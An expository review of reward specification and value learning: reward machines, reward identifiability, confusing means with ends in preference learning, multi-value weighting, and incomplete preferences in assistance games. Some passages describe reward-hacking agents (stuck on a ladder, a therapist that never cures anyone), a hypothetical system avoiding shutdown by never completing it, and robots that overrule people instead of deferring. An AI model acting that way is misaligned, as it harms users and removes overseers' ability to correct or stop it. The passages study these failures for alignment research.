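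A *reward machine* stores this kind of information in a fixed number of memory states and uses them to decide which reward to give. For the treats, three states would be enough: nobody has had a treat, Ann has had one, or Bea has had one. *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that these machines can express every Markov reward and some that depend on history. But a reward machine can't keep an unlimited count because its memory is finite, so it couldn't check that a robot had returned every favour if there was no limit to how many it might receive. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) introduces a more powerful version that can count.

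A machine that acts for several people may need memory even if each person's own rewards are Markov. Suppose a robot gives Ann's and Bea's interests equal weight today, but Ann discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 a day and Bea by 0.5. The robot then gives Ann's rewards three days from now a weight of 0.729 and Bea's a weight of 0.125. If it returned to equal weights each morning, it could abandon the previous day's plans. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that the robot can avoid this by remembering one number for each objective instead of the whole history.

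### Alternatives to a single reward

Another approach is to use several rewards at once. If the robot received one kind of reward for each treat it gave Ann and another for each treat it gave Bea, the fair policies would be the ones that earned some of both. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) investigates when several Markov rewards can pick out a set of acceptable policies, and finds that they sometimes can when a single reward can't. But we then need a rule for combining the rewards, and Bowling and colleagues note that gaining this expressive power means violating at least one of their axioms.

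*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. They include reward machines, several methods that use more than one reward, and linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually". Reward machines and temporal logic can each express some tasks that the other can't. The most expressive methods allow almost any ordering of policies, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that there is no practical way to optimise them in general. All 17 methods produce a complete ranking of policies, so none of them can leave two policies unranked against each other.

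## Can a learner tell ends from means by watching choices?

Alice may eat vegetables because she enjoys them or because they keep her well. In the earlier model of her dinners, she is well the next day with probability 0.9 after vegetables and 0.6 after ice cream, and she gets a reward of 1 for each day she is well. If she starts out well and we discount later rewards by a factor of 0.9 a day, always eating vegetables has an expected return of 9.1 and always eating ice cream has one of 6.4. Now suppose her reward ignores her health and gives her 0.81 for each plate of vegetables and 0.54 for each bowl of ice cream. The expected returns become 8.1 and 5.4. Every plan for her dinners has an expected return exactly 1 lower than before, so the two rewards rank all the plans in the same order and by the same margins. The assistant therefore can't tell which reward is hers, however long it watches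 these dinners.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

The vegetable reward comes from the health reward by *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it with a function Φ that assigns a number to each state. For a step from state *s* to state *s′*, the new reward is

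$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each step adds an amount for the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount, so over a long sequence only the Φ of the starting state remains. Every plan's return changes by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Designers use shaping to speed up learning because it lets them reward progress towards a goal without changing which behaviour is best.

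For Alice, Φ is 1 when she is well and 0 when she is ill. Shaping cancels the 1 she gets for her health on days when she is well, and adds 0.9 if she is well the next day. The added reward averages 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 after vegetables and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 after ice cream. The reward function now rewards the means (what she eats) instead of the end (her health).

Other rewards fit her behaviour but tell us even less about her values. A reward of 0 for everything makes every behaviour optimal. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often a person takes it also reproduces anyone's choices. If Alice eats vegetables on 80% of days and ice cream on the rest, rewards of log 0.8 for vegetables and log 0.2 for ice cream fit her perfectly under the usual model of noisy choice, but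 they only restate how often she chooses each.

Many different sets of rewards can explain Alice's behaviour because it gives us only two numbers, her chance of choosing vegetables when she is well and when she is ill, while a reward for each combination of state and dinner takes four. Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices often remove the extra unknowns by assuming that they already know the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly but may mispredict what people will do after a change in policy.

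Recent work has extended this result. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats the ambiguity as a property of the model that no better estimator could remove. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for very general sets of states and actions. In a fixed environment, we can recover rewards only up to shaping and changes to the rewards for events that never happen.

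*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula for all the rewards that fit a given behaviour and uses priors, such as a preference for sparse rewards (those that are zero almost everywhere), to choose among them. A preference for sparsity wouldn't help Alice's assistant, because its two candidate rewards can be made equally sparse. The health reward is non-zero in two of the four combinations, the ones where she is well. If we subtract 0.54 from the vegetable reward for both dinners, which changes no choice, that reward is also non-zero in two, the ones where she eats vegetables.

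### What other data can settle

Skalse and colleagues work out what a learner could recover from unlimited amounts of several kinds of data. These are some of their results for a fixed environment:

| Data | Rewards the learner still can't tell apart |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any rewards with the same best actions |
| Noisy behaviour, in which better actions are more likely | Rewards that differ by shaping, or only in how they divide an action's average reward among its possible results |
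| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Rewards that differ by shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, or on steps that never come up |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards that differ only on impossible steps |

Noise in a person's choices helps a learner estimate how much better one fragment is than another. In the usual model, a person picks the better of two fragments 73% of the time if their scores differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. If the person never made a mistake, the learner could tell only which fragment was better.

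If people compare short fragments of behaviour and judge each one only by the rewards inside it, a learner can recover almost the whole reward function, as the last row of the table shows. It should then be able to tell health from vegetables. But to judge fragments this way, Alice would have to ignore what a week of ice cream will do to her next week.

Rewards learned from behaviour also carry over badly to new circumstances. Suppose the assistant knows only that a bowl of ice cream is worth 0.54 to Alice on average, and that her chance of being well the next day is 0.6. She might get 0.9 when she is well and nothing when she is ill, or nothing when she is well and 1.35 when she is ill. If a healthier recipe raises her chance of being well to 0.95, the ice cream is worth 0.855 under the first reward, which is more than the 0.81 for vegetables, and less than 0.07 under the second. Skalse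 and colleagues prove that where the chances have changed, a learner with this kind of ambiguity could assign an action any average reward. The proof requires rewards that depend on the result of an action as well as on the action itself.

### Is it a goal or a mistake?

These results assume that Alice chooses well, or at least chooses better dinners more often. If we drop that assumption, the ambiguity becomes much greater. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns her rewards into behaviour, including her biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Suppose Alice always eats vegetables. All of these explanations fit:

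- She cares about nothing and eats vegetables regardless.
- She gets a reward for eating vegetables and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- She gets a penalty for eating vegetables and always takes the largest immediate penalty.

We would normally reject the last explanation because it is perverse, but a machine could not reject it as too complicated. Any explanation of Alice's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, and these three contain little else. A realistic account, with her concern for her health, her forgetfulness and her weakness for sweets, would take longer to write down. We can also reverse any realistic account by making her want the opposite of everything and her planner fail systematically, and the result is about the same length.

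The argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic account was the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would have this property.

They also use an earlier theorem to show how badly a machine can do if it has no idea which reward function is right. Whatever it does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. More observations don't help, because the machine in their argument already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly.

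They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they go wrong, and that it can't get these from behaviour alone. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. The theorem leaves open that a few modest ones, such as that people usually know what they are eating, could be useful. But somebody has to choose them, and a wrong choice can make the learner mistake means for ends.

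### Judging a fragment by where it leads

The common method of learning rewards from comparisons, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, assumes that a person adds up the rewards within each fragment and tends to choose the fragment with the higher total. But if we show a chess player two fragments of a game, she will probably choose the one that ends in the stronger position, although nobody has won yet. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore propose that people score a fragment by its *bootstrapped return*:

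$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T)$$

At the last step, *t* = *T*, *V*(*s*ₜ) is the return the person expects from that state onwards. The probability that she chooses one fragment over another is σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* is the first fragment's score minus the second's.

Marklund and colleagues study what the common method learns when people choose in this way. Suppose each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, one leading to state A and the other to state B. The reward in the starting state cancels, so the person's choice depends only on *V*(A) − *V*(B), but the learner attributes it to a difference in reward between A and B. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals *V* plus a constant, so the learner mistakes what a state leads to for what it is worth in itself.

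Longer fragments produce a mixture, because some of the rewards within them also affect the choice. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function *r̂* *conflates* reward and expected return to degree β if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive number *c*, some number *k* and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers *c* and *k* only change the scale and the zero point. *V*∗ is the expected return of a state under the best policy, counted relative to the best long-run average:

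$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t) - r_*\big) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

where *r*∗ is that average. So *V*∗ measures how much better things will go from a state than they go on average.

Confusing immediate reward with expected return is harmless in Alice's two-state model, because being well gives her 1 more than being ill on both measures. It might seem fairly harmless in general, since a machine that collects rewards for useful steps should at least take useful steps.

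### An agent that never leaves the means

With three states, the result can be much worse. In the example that Marklund and colleagues give, an agent can "move" or "stay":

| State | True reward | Move leads to | Stay leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Means with probability ε, otherwise common | Common |
| Means | −1 | End | Means |
| End | *M* | Common | Common |

Let ε be 1/100 and *M* be 20. An agent that always moves waits 100 steps on average in the common state, then spends one step at the means and one at the end. It collects −1 + 20 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step, which is the best it can do. The worst it can do is stay at the means forever, which gives −1 a step.

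If the learned reward is 1 at the means and correct everywhere else, the full cycle gives a learned reward of 1 + 20 = 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step. Staying at the means gives 1 a step, so the agent stays there and gets a true reward of −1 a step forever. The same happens whenever the learned reward at the means is above about 0.2, which is 1% of the reward at the end.

Even a little conflation is enough for the agent to get stuck. If we set *V*∗ to 0 in the common state, it is about 18.6 at the means and 19.8 at the end. The means are unpleasant, but an agent there is one step from a large reward, so its expected return is nearly as high as at the end. A mixture with β = 0.1 puts the reward at the means at about −0.9 + 1.86 = 0.96, close to the 1 we just tried. The agent already gets stuck when β is a little above 0.06.

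Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen with any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. Their bounds are cautious. For a β of at least 0.1, the proof requires *M* above 900 and ε below 1/30, though an *M* of 20 is enough in our example.

They also prove that the common learning method leads to the same outcome in this example when people's comparisons of single steps reflect *V*∗. With ε at 1/100, the reward at the end then only has to exceed about 1.01, barely enough to offset the loss from passing through the means. With *M* at 20, a person in the model chooses a step that reaches the end over one that stays at the means about 77% of the time, so she usually shows the right preference. But the learner infers that the end is only about 1.2 better than the means, when the true difference in reward is 21. It then doesn't account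 for how rarely the agent can reach the end.

An environment is dangerous in this way when the agent can't return often to states with high reward but can return often to states that lead to high reward and are bad in themselves. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* is an example. An agent must climb a ladder to get a key and finish the level, and after finishing it can't collect any more reward. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards, and some stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

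Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the system has learned to treat short periods of resistance as rewarding, and cured patients stop coming, its best policy could be to repeat the short exercises and never cure anyone. They suggest that conflating means with ends could even make a system avoid being switched off. If people want it to shut down and it learns to treat steps towards shutting down as rewarding, it gets more reward by repeating those steps without finishing.

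The therapist and the shutdown case are hypothetical. The theorems about the stuck agent cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and expected return. The agents on the ladder are better evidence that something similar happens in practice. A designer watching one of them would notice the problem quickly, but it would be harder to notice in a therapist whose patients seemed to be making progress.

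### Recording why something matters

A better choice model could reduce the confusion, but de Font-Reaulx thinks part of the trouble is the way researchers represent values. A utility function can show that Miriam ranks being vaccinated above not being vaccinated, and by how much. It can't show that she wants the vaccine because she wants to avoid flu. He proposes that we calculate how much she values an outcome *o* from two parts:

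$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here *r*(*o*) is what she values in *o* for its own sake, and each *x* is another outcome that she thinks *o* would affect. The impact is the difference that *o* makes, by her own estimate of the chances:

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)\big]\,\big[V(x) - V(\text{not } x)\big]$$

Suppose Miriam assigns −100 to having flu and 0 to not having it. She thinks her risk is 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it. The impact of the vaccine is (0.04 − 0.10) × (−100) = 6. If she assigns −1 to the injection itself because she dislikes needles, being vaccinated is worth −1 + 6 = 5 to her.

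A learner that had recorded only the 5 would keep booking injections for her after she became immune. With the formula, it could calculate that the injection is now worth −1, because the vaccine no longer makes any difference and only the needle still matters. It could also predict that she would prefer a nasal spray with the same protection, though she had never seen one. If a new strain of flu raised her risk to 40% without the vaccine and 16% with it, the injection would be worth −1 + 24 = 23, and she would probably travel further to get it.

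This is de Font-Reaulx's answer to what he calls the *value generalisation problem*, how to predict the values that people's choices don't reveal. Statistics about similar people work well for recommending music, but a powerful machine could bring about unprecedented outcomes, such as a new kind of catastrophe, for which there are no statistics. De Font-Reaulx has never met a certain cousin of Emmanuel Macron, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin probably cares about his own health.

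The formula needs a small correction before we can apply it along a chain. Suppose an appointment guarantees Miriam the injection, which she otherwise wouldn't get. The appointment should be worth 5, the same as the injection. But if we also use the formula for *not* being vaccinated, we get −6, because the impact is negative. The appointment then makes a difference of 5 − (−6) = 11, which counts the protection twice. We can avoid this by measuring each outcome against its absence and setting the value of the absence to 0. A vaccine shortage that cut her chance of an injection from 0.9 to 0.2 would then be worth −0.7 × 5 = −3.5, even if she had never faced a shortage.

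We also have to count only direct effects. If flu is bad partly because it makes her miss work, the −100 already includes the missed work, and we shouldn't add it again. The effects also have to be causal, so a negative flu test, which is only a sign of health, shouldn't be given the value of health. De Font-Reaulx handles this by asking what would happen if we brought about the outcome directly, without learning anything about its causes.

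He concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, contrary to what many people in AI safety assume. This seems too quick, because the learner must already know that Miriam wants to avoid flu before the formula can predict that she wants the vaccine. The formula doesn't predict *r*, the part she values for its own sake. If there are many such values, they may be just as messy as other writers fear. Adding up impacts also assumes that the outcomes contribute separately, which failed for food and wine. Still, most everyday wants are probably wants for means, so a learner that could work them out from a smaller set of ends would have much less to learn from behaviour.

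### False beliefs

The formula uses the agent's own probabilities, so it can account for mistaken beliefs. The man who smokes because he thinks it barely affects his health might assign 5 to the enjoyment of smoking and −100 to serious illness, and think smoking raises his risk of illness by one percentage point. Smoking is then worth 5 − 1 = 4 to him. If it actually raises the risk by 15 points, smoking would be worth 5 − 15 = −10 to him once he knew that. A machine that represented his ends and his beliefs separately could calculate both numbers.

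But the machine first has to find out what the smoker believes. If it assumes that he knows the real risk when he doesn't, it will mistake his false belief for a strong desire, inferring that he enjoys smoking more than 15 points' worth because otherwise he would stop. Rawat and Rust confirm that behaviour alone does not determine both preferences and beliefs. We can infer one if we already know the other. They cite a study that assumes professional tennis players want to win their service games and infers what they believe about their chances from the direction of their serves. It would be much riskier to assume that we know what a smoker wants.

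Rival models of choice deal with false beliefs differently. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a fragment by *regret*, which is how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Marklund and Van Roy compare this with the other two models:

| Model | How a person scores a fragment | What the learner infers if her beliefs are false |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | By the rewards within it | It may mistake her expectations for rewards |
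| Regret | By how little its actions fall short of the best ones | It may invent a reward to explain her error |
| Bootstrapped return | By the rewards within it and the return she expects afterwards | It can recover her rewards and her false expectations separately |

In one example, a robot should reach some treasure as quickly as possible. The person judging it wrongly thinks that if it leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so she prefers a path to the left. A learner that uses the regret model, and is given the grid's true layout, interprets her preference as if she knew the layout too, and infers that there must be a large reward on the left. A learner that uses the bootstrapped model can infer that she expects a large return from there, without assigning any reward to that square.

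Regret works well when people's beliefs are correct. In the three-state example, moving on from the means involves no regret, while staying there adds about 1.19 of regret per step. So if a learner mistook negative regret for reward, the agent would still complete the cycle. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues noted in 2024 that this substitution preserves the best policies. But they found that agents did poorly in several test environments when the learned numbers only approximated regret.

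To test the bootstrapped model, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the same goal from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons, a lot for a grid of 25 squares, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated choices followed the model exactly, so the experiment shows that the method can work if the model is right, but not whether real people choose that way.

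What a learner can infer depends on which options are compared as well as on its model. When both steps start from the same state, the choice between them depends only on *V*, so even a learner with the right model can't separate reward from expectation without further assumptions. But if two fragments end in the same state, Alice's expectations about what follows are the same for both and cancel out. Comparing such fragments made learning faster in the simulations, especially when expectations were strong. For example, the assistant could describe two weeks in which Alice is equally well every day and equally healthy at the end, one with vegetables and one with ice cream. If she chooses the ice cream, she probably likes it better.

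### Asking why, and changing the circumstances

The assistant could also ask her. Hume pointed out that a man asked why he exercises will mention his health, and then the pain of sickness, but can't say why he hates pain. De Font-Reaulx notes that such answers trace the chain from means to ends in reverse. A few questions could therefore reveal links that the assistant would need thousands of comparisons to infer, or couldn't infer from any comparison in a fixed environment.

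But people's answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them. The assistant needs some reason to think that Alice is honest and knows why she eats what she does. She may say "for my health" because it sounds better than habit. Her answer is most useful as a prediction that the assistant can check. If she eats vegetables only for her health, she should switch when the assistant finds an equally healthy ice cream that she finds tastier.

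This kind of check works even without Alice's answer. With the original ice cream, the health reward and the vegetable reward predicted the same dinners. If a new recipe gives her a 0.95 chance of being well, the health reward predicts that she will usually choose ice cream, and the vegetable reward predicts that her choices won't change. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two environments with different enough probabilities can determine the rewards up to a constant. Applying this to Alice assumes that she chooses well in both environments and that the assistant knows what she believes. If she doesn't trust the new recipe, she will go on eating vegetables for her health, and the assistant will wrongly conclude that she enjoys them.

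Ends can change during the experiment, too. After years of eating vegetables for her health, Alice may have come to like them. De Font-Reaulx's formula can represent this as a rise in *r*, say from −1 to 2, but it doesn't explain or predict the rise. A learner that relied on her old reasons would wrongly predict that she would switch to the healthier ice cream. Something similar may have happened in evolution. Marklund and colleagues mention research that explains the desires for food and play in this way. Both helped our ancestors reproduce, but people now want them without thinking about reproduction. A learner that treated these desires only as means to having children would be wrong about what almost everyone wants.

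Korsgaard's mink coats raise a different difficulty for experiments. People value the coats partly for their own sake, but only because winters are cold. If the assistant observed people in a world where nobody got cold, it would find that they no longer cared about the coats and wrongly classify them as mere means. A better test would keep the winters cold and offer people a warmer plastic parka, to see whether they still choose mink.

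## How can several values, priorities and gaps be built into a system?

Once Alice's assistant has identified the things she values for their own sake, it still has to model how they combine. Designers have tried fixed weights, sets of utility functions and strict priorities. Each method relies on assumptions about her values that may be false.

### Measuring values, then weighing them

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide the task in two. A *grounding function* measures how far an option realises each value, and a person's *value system* ranks the options by weighing those measurements. In their example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower one by motorway:

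| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The scores are negative because they represent the time and fuel used. The driver cares more about efficiency, and the city centre is more efficient, but she prefers the motorway because it saves so much fuel. If efficiency had lexical priority, she would drive through the city centre.

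The method assumes that everyone shares one grounding function and differs only in the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail. For example, some people understand fairness as balanced give and take, and others as an equal division of work. A learner built on a single meaning could misclassify a disagreement about what fairness is as one about how much it matters.

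To learn the grounding function, the system needs experts who compare two sequences of behaviour on one value at a time and report how much better one of them is. The order alone isn't enough. If the learner gave the city centre −1.0 for efficiency instead of −1.8, it would still rank the routes correctly on efficiency, but the city centre's total would rise to −4.0 and the driver would seem to prefer it. Each comparison is therefore a number between 0 and 1:

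$$y = \frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)} + e^{A(\tau')}}$$

where *A*(τ) is how far the sequence τ realises the value. The usual model of noisy choice has the same formula, but here *y* represents the strength of a preference and not how often someone chooses τ. For sustainability, an expert comparing the motorway with the city centre should report about 0.69.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of comparisons links all the sequences and the learner fits the numbers perfectly, it recovers each sequence's score up to a constant that is the same for every sequence and so doesn't affect any weighted ranking. Few experts could reliably report a number as precise as 0.69, so the researchers suggest asking them to rate each sequence on a scale and calculating *y* from the ratings.

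In the second step, the system observes a person's behaviour and adjusts the weights until someone acting on them would take the same actions in the same situations as often as that person does. This is inverse reinforcement learning with only one unknown for each value. The method assumes that the worth of a sequence is the sum of the worth of its steps, that weights are fixed and never negative, and that people consider anything besides these values only to break ties.

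### Firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, which has 1,200 states, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses between actions such as evacuating people and containing the fire. The two values are professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, and "proximity", which means saving as many lives as possible even under dangerous conditions.

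With 10,000 pairs of sequences to compare, the learned grounding function ranked more than 98% of test pairs correctly under each of six weightings. The learner then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within 0.002, and the value systems it learned ranked more than 99% of test pairs correctly. The weights had a moderate effect on behaviour. Firefighters who cared only about professionalism averaged 4.89 on professionalism and 2.91 on proximity, while those who cared only about proximity averaged 4.26 on professionalism and 3.51 on proximity.

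The second simulation used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Learning the grounding function was easy, because each value was simply one of the features that the learner could observe. The weights were harder:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The learned weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

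The learned weights led to the same routes as the driver's own. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so someone who doesn't care about fuel can drive exactly like someone who does. But when Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared random pairs of trips, including bad ones the driver would never take, the learned weights agreed with her ranking only 95% of the time. The difference could also matter if the city opened a slow route that saved fuel, because the assistant might recommend it to a driver who only cared about getting home quickly.

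These results show that the method can work when people fit its assumptions. All the firefighters and drivers were simulated agents that weighed their values linearly. The learner found the weights from each agent's complete policy instead of a sample of its behaviour. The firefighters also followed the same noisy choice rule that the learner assumed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is still unclear how far the results would apply to real data.

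### What fixed weights can't choose

Suppose Alice is choosing a holiday and cares about adventure and rest. The first holiday scores 10 for adventure and 0 for rest, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 for both. If adventure has a weight of *w* and rest a weight of 1 − *w*, the totals are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. At least one of the first two totals is always 5 or more, so no weighting picks the third holiday. But many people would choose it, because they don't want a holiday with no rest or no adventure.

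If Alice always chose the third holiday, a learner that assumed linear weights would misunderstand her badly. Let *a* and *b* be the weights on adventure and rest, neither of them negative. Under the usual model of noisy choice, the probability that she picks the third holiday is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{6a-4b} + e^{6b-4a}}$$

The two exponents add up to 2(*a* + *b*), so raising either weight above zero can only lower *P*. The best fit is *a* = *b* = 0, which makes *P* one third. The learner would infer that Alice cares about neither adventure nor rest and picks her holidays at random.

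We can represent her choice with a sum if each further unit of a value adds less than the one before. With square roots, for example, the first two holidays score about 3.16 and the third scores 2 + 2 = 4. But if we take the square root of the total adventure in a year, the worth of today's adventure depends on how much she has already had, so the assistant has to remember the past, as the robot did when it gave out treats fairly. Linear weights avoid this because the score for a year is the sum of the scores for its days.

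The designer also has to know over what period to balance the values. If Alice takes two holidays, one of each extreme kind gives her a total of (10, 10), which is better than the (8, 8) from two balanced ones. But she might still want some rest on every holiday, which is a different preference from wanting balance across both.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider replacing the weights with a neural network, which could represent much more complicated ways of combining values, but they worry that it would be hard to interpret. They are more hopeful about weights that depend on context. For instance, a driver might usually favour efficiency but favour sustainability in densely populated areas.

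Another approach is to keep the weights fixed and make the value an action adds depend on earlier actions. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated household robot that sets its own goals. The robot's character is a list of seven weights, for values such as achievement, stimulation and looking after the home. A language model proposes the goals it predicts will add the most weighted value, and a conventional planner works out the actions. Similar actions add less and less value, because otherwise the robot could keep cleaning a clean table forever. Reading a book in a dark room adds value only if the robot has first switched on the light.

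### Forcing a choice across a gap

A weighted sum ranks every pair of options, even if the person whose values it represents doesn't. Benavoli and colleagues argue that the usual way of collecting data hides this problem. Developers of language models show people two answers and ask which is better, and usually don't let them reply that neither is better.

Their argument uses a model called the *assistance game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced. A robot has a proposal and can carry it out, do nothing, or defer to a person, who then accepts or rejects it. Suppose the robot thinks the proposal is equally likely to be 4 points better or 2 points worse than doing nothing. Carrying it out has an expected gain of 1. If the person always judges correctly, deferring has an expected gain of 2, because she accepts only the good proposals. If she makes a mistake one time in five,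 deferring still has an expected gain of 1.4.

But if the robot is certain that the proposal is better by 1, deferring to someone who makes mistakes is worth only 0.8, so the robot doesn't ask. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never gains by deferring if it is certain about a person's utilities and knows that she sometimes makes mistakes. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

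A gap in someone's ranking can look like a tendency to make mistakes. Alice's two utility functions give law at 81,000 scores of (8, 2) and music (3, 7), so she ranks neither above the other. If someone forces her to choose, Benavoli and colleagues suppose that she combines the functions with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Let *t* be the average weight on the first function and τ its standard deviation. If *x* is better than *y* by *d*₁ on the first function and by *d*₂ on the second, the probability that she picks *x* is approximately

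$$P(x \text{ over } y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With *t* at 0.55 and τ at 0.1, Alice picks law at 81,000 over music 69% of the time. She picks law at 80,000, which scores (7, 1), over music 31% of the time. Both functions put the better-paid legal job first, so she never hesitates between the two legal jobs.

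A learner that assumes a single utility function will infer that Alice often gets her own preferences wrong. If it averages her two functions with a weight of 0.55, it will assign law a utility of 5.3 and music 4.8. Letting her decide has an expected utility of about 5.1, because she picks music 31% of the time. So if the learner is certain of these numbers, it will put her into law without asking. But Alice hasn't made a mistake, because neither career is better by her own standards.

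Benavoli and colleagues' theorem shows that forced choices can give a machine a bad reason to overrule people, and that collecting more of these choices won't remove it. This is narrower than their conclusion that the current way of aligning AI systems with human preferences is flawed from the start. The robot in the theorem refuses to defer only if it is certain about Alice's utilities, and an uncertain robot might still ask her. The theorem also assumes a particular account of how people choose when forced to, though the paper cites other accounts with similar effects.

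### Letting people answer "neither"

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people leave options unranked and learning several utility functions from their answers. In one simulation with two functions, a person chooses between options with utilities of (9.47, 3.05) and (7.25, 1.79). She selects only the first because it is better on both functions. When she compares the first option with one at (9.1, 8.88), each is better on one function, so she keeps both. From 100 choices among 60 options, the learner recovered two functions that would produce the same choices. It recovered only the order of the options on each function, so the results can't provide weights like those of the drivers in Shanghai.

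In the assistance game, one action is now better than another only if it scores higher on every function. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, under this rule, deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, whether or not the robot is certain about her utilities. So Alice no longer loses control just because her ranking has a gap.

This protection doesn't cover cases where neither deferring nor acting gives a better result. Suppose Alice is a musician and the robot proposes law at 81,000. In the model, she keeps what she has unless the proposal is better, so if the robot defers, she stays in music at (3, 7). If it acts without asking, she gets law at (8, 2). Neither result is better, so the theorem doesn't imply that the robot should defer. Benavoli and colleagues say the robot takes no action in such cases, but a designer would have to add that as a further rule. For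 example, the robot could act alone only when every function favours acting, and otherwise ask.

Such a robot would have to ask often, and asking takes people's time. Benavoli and colleagues show that if a robot is penalised for sending messages and is certain about Alice's utilities, it never defers to her, even when she is perfectly rational. They advise people who want to keep supervising the robot not to impose this penalty. The robot should also stay uncertain about her utilities, because people make mistakes. If one option is better on every utility function but Alice might reject it by accident, a robot certain about her utilities does better by ignoring her.

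### Is it a gap, a tie or noise?

When Alice answers "neither", she might mean that the options are equally good, or that she can't tell them apart. Benavoli and colleagues model the second case with a single utility function and a threshold σ. Alice notices which option is better only if their utilities differ by more than σ, just as people can't hear very small differences in pitch.

One slight improvement can distinguish a gap from an exact tie, as Raz and Thornley pointed out, but it can't always distinguish a gap from a threshold. Suppose music has a utility of 0, law at 80,000 has a utility of −0.6σ, and law at 81,000 has a utility of 0.6σ. Alice can tell the two law jobs apart because they differ by 1.2σ, which is more than the threshold of σ. But each is within σ of music, so she answers "neither" when she compares either one with music.

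Two improvements are enough. Suppose Alice notices every raise of 1,000 and answers "neither" when she compares law at 79,000 with music. Then each explanation predicts something different about the better-paid jobs:

| Why she answered "neither" | Law at 80,000 or music? | Law at 81,000 or music? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | Law | Law |
| Differences up to σ are unnoticeable | Law or neither | Law |
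| Gap | Law or neither | Law or neither |

On the threshold explanation, law at 79,000 is at most σ below music. Two noticeable raises add more than 2σ, so law at 81,000 must be noticeably better than music. If Alice still answers "neither", a single utility function with a fixed threshold can't explain her answers.

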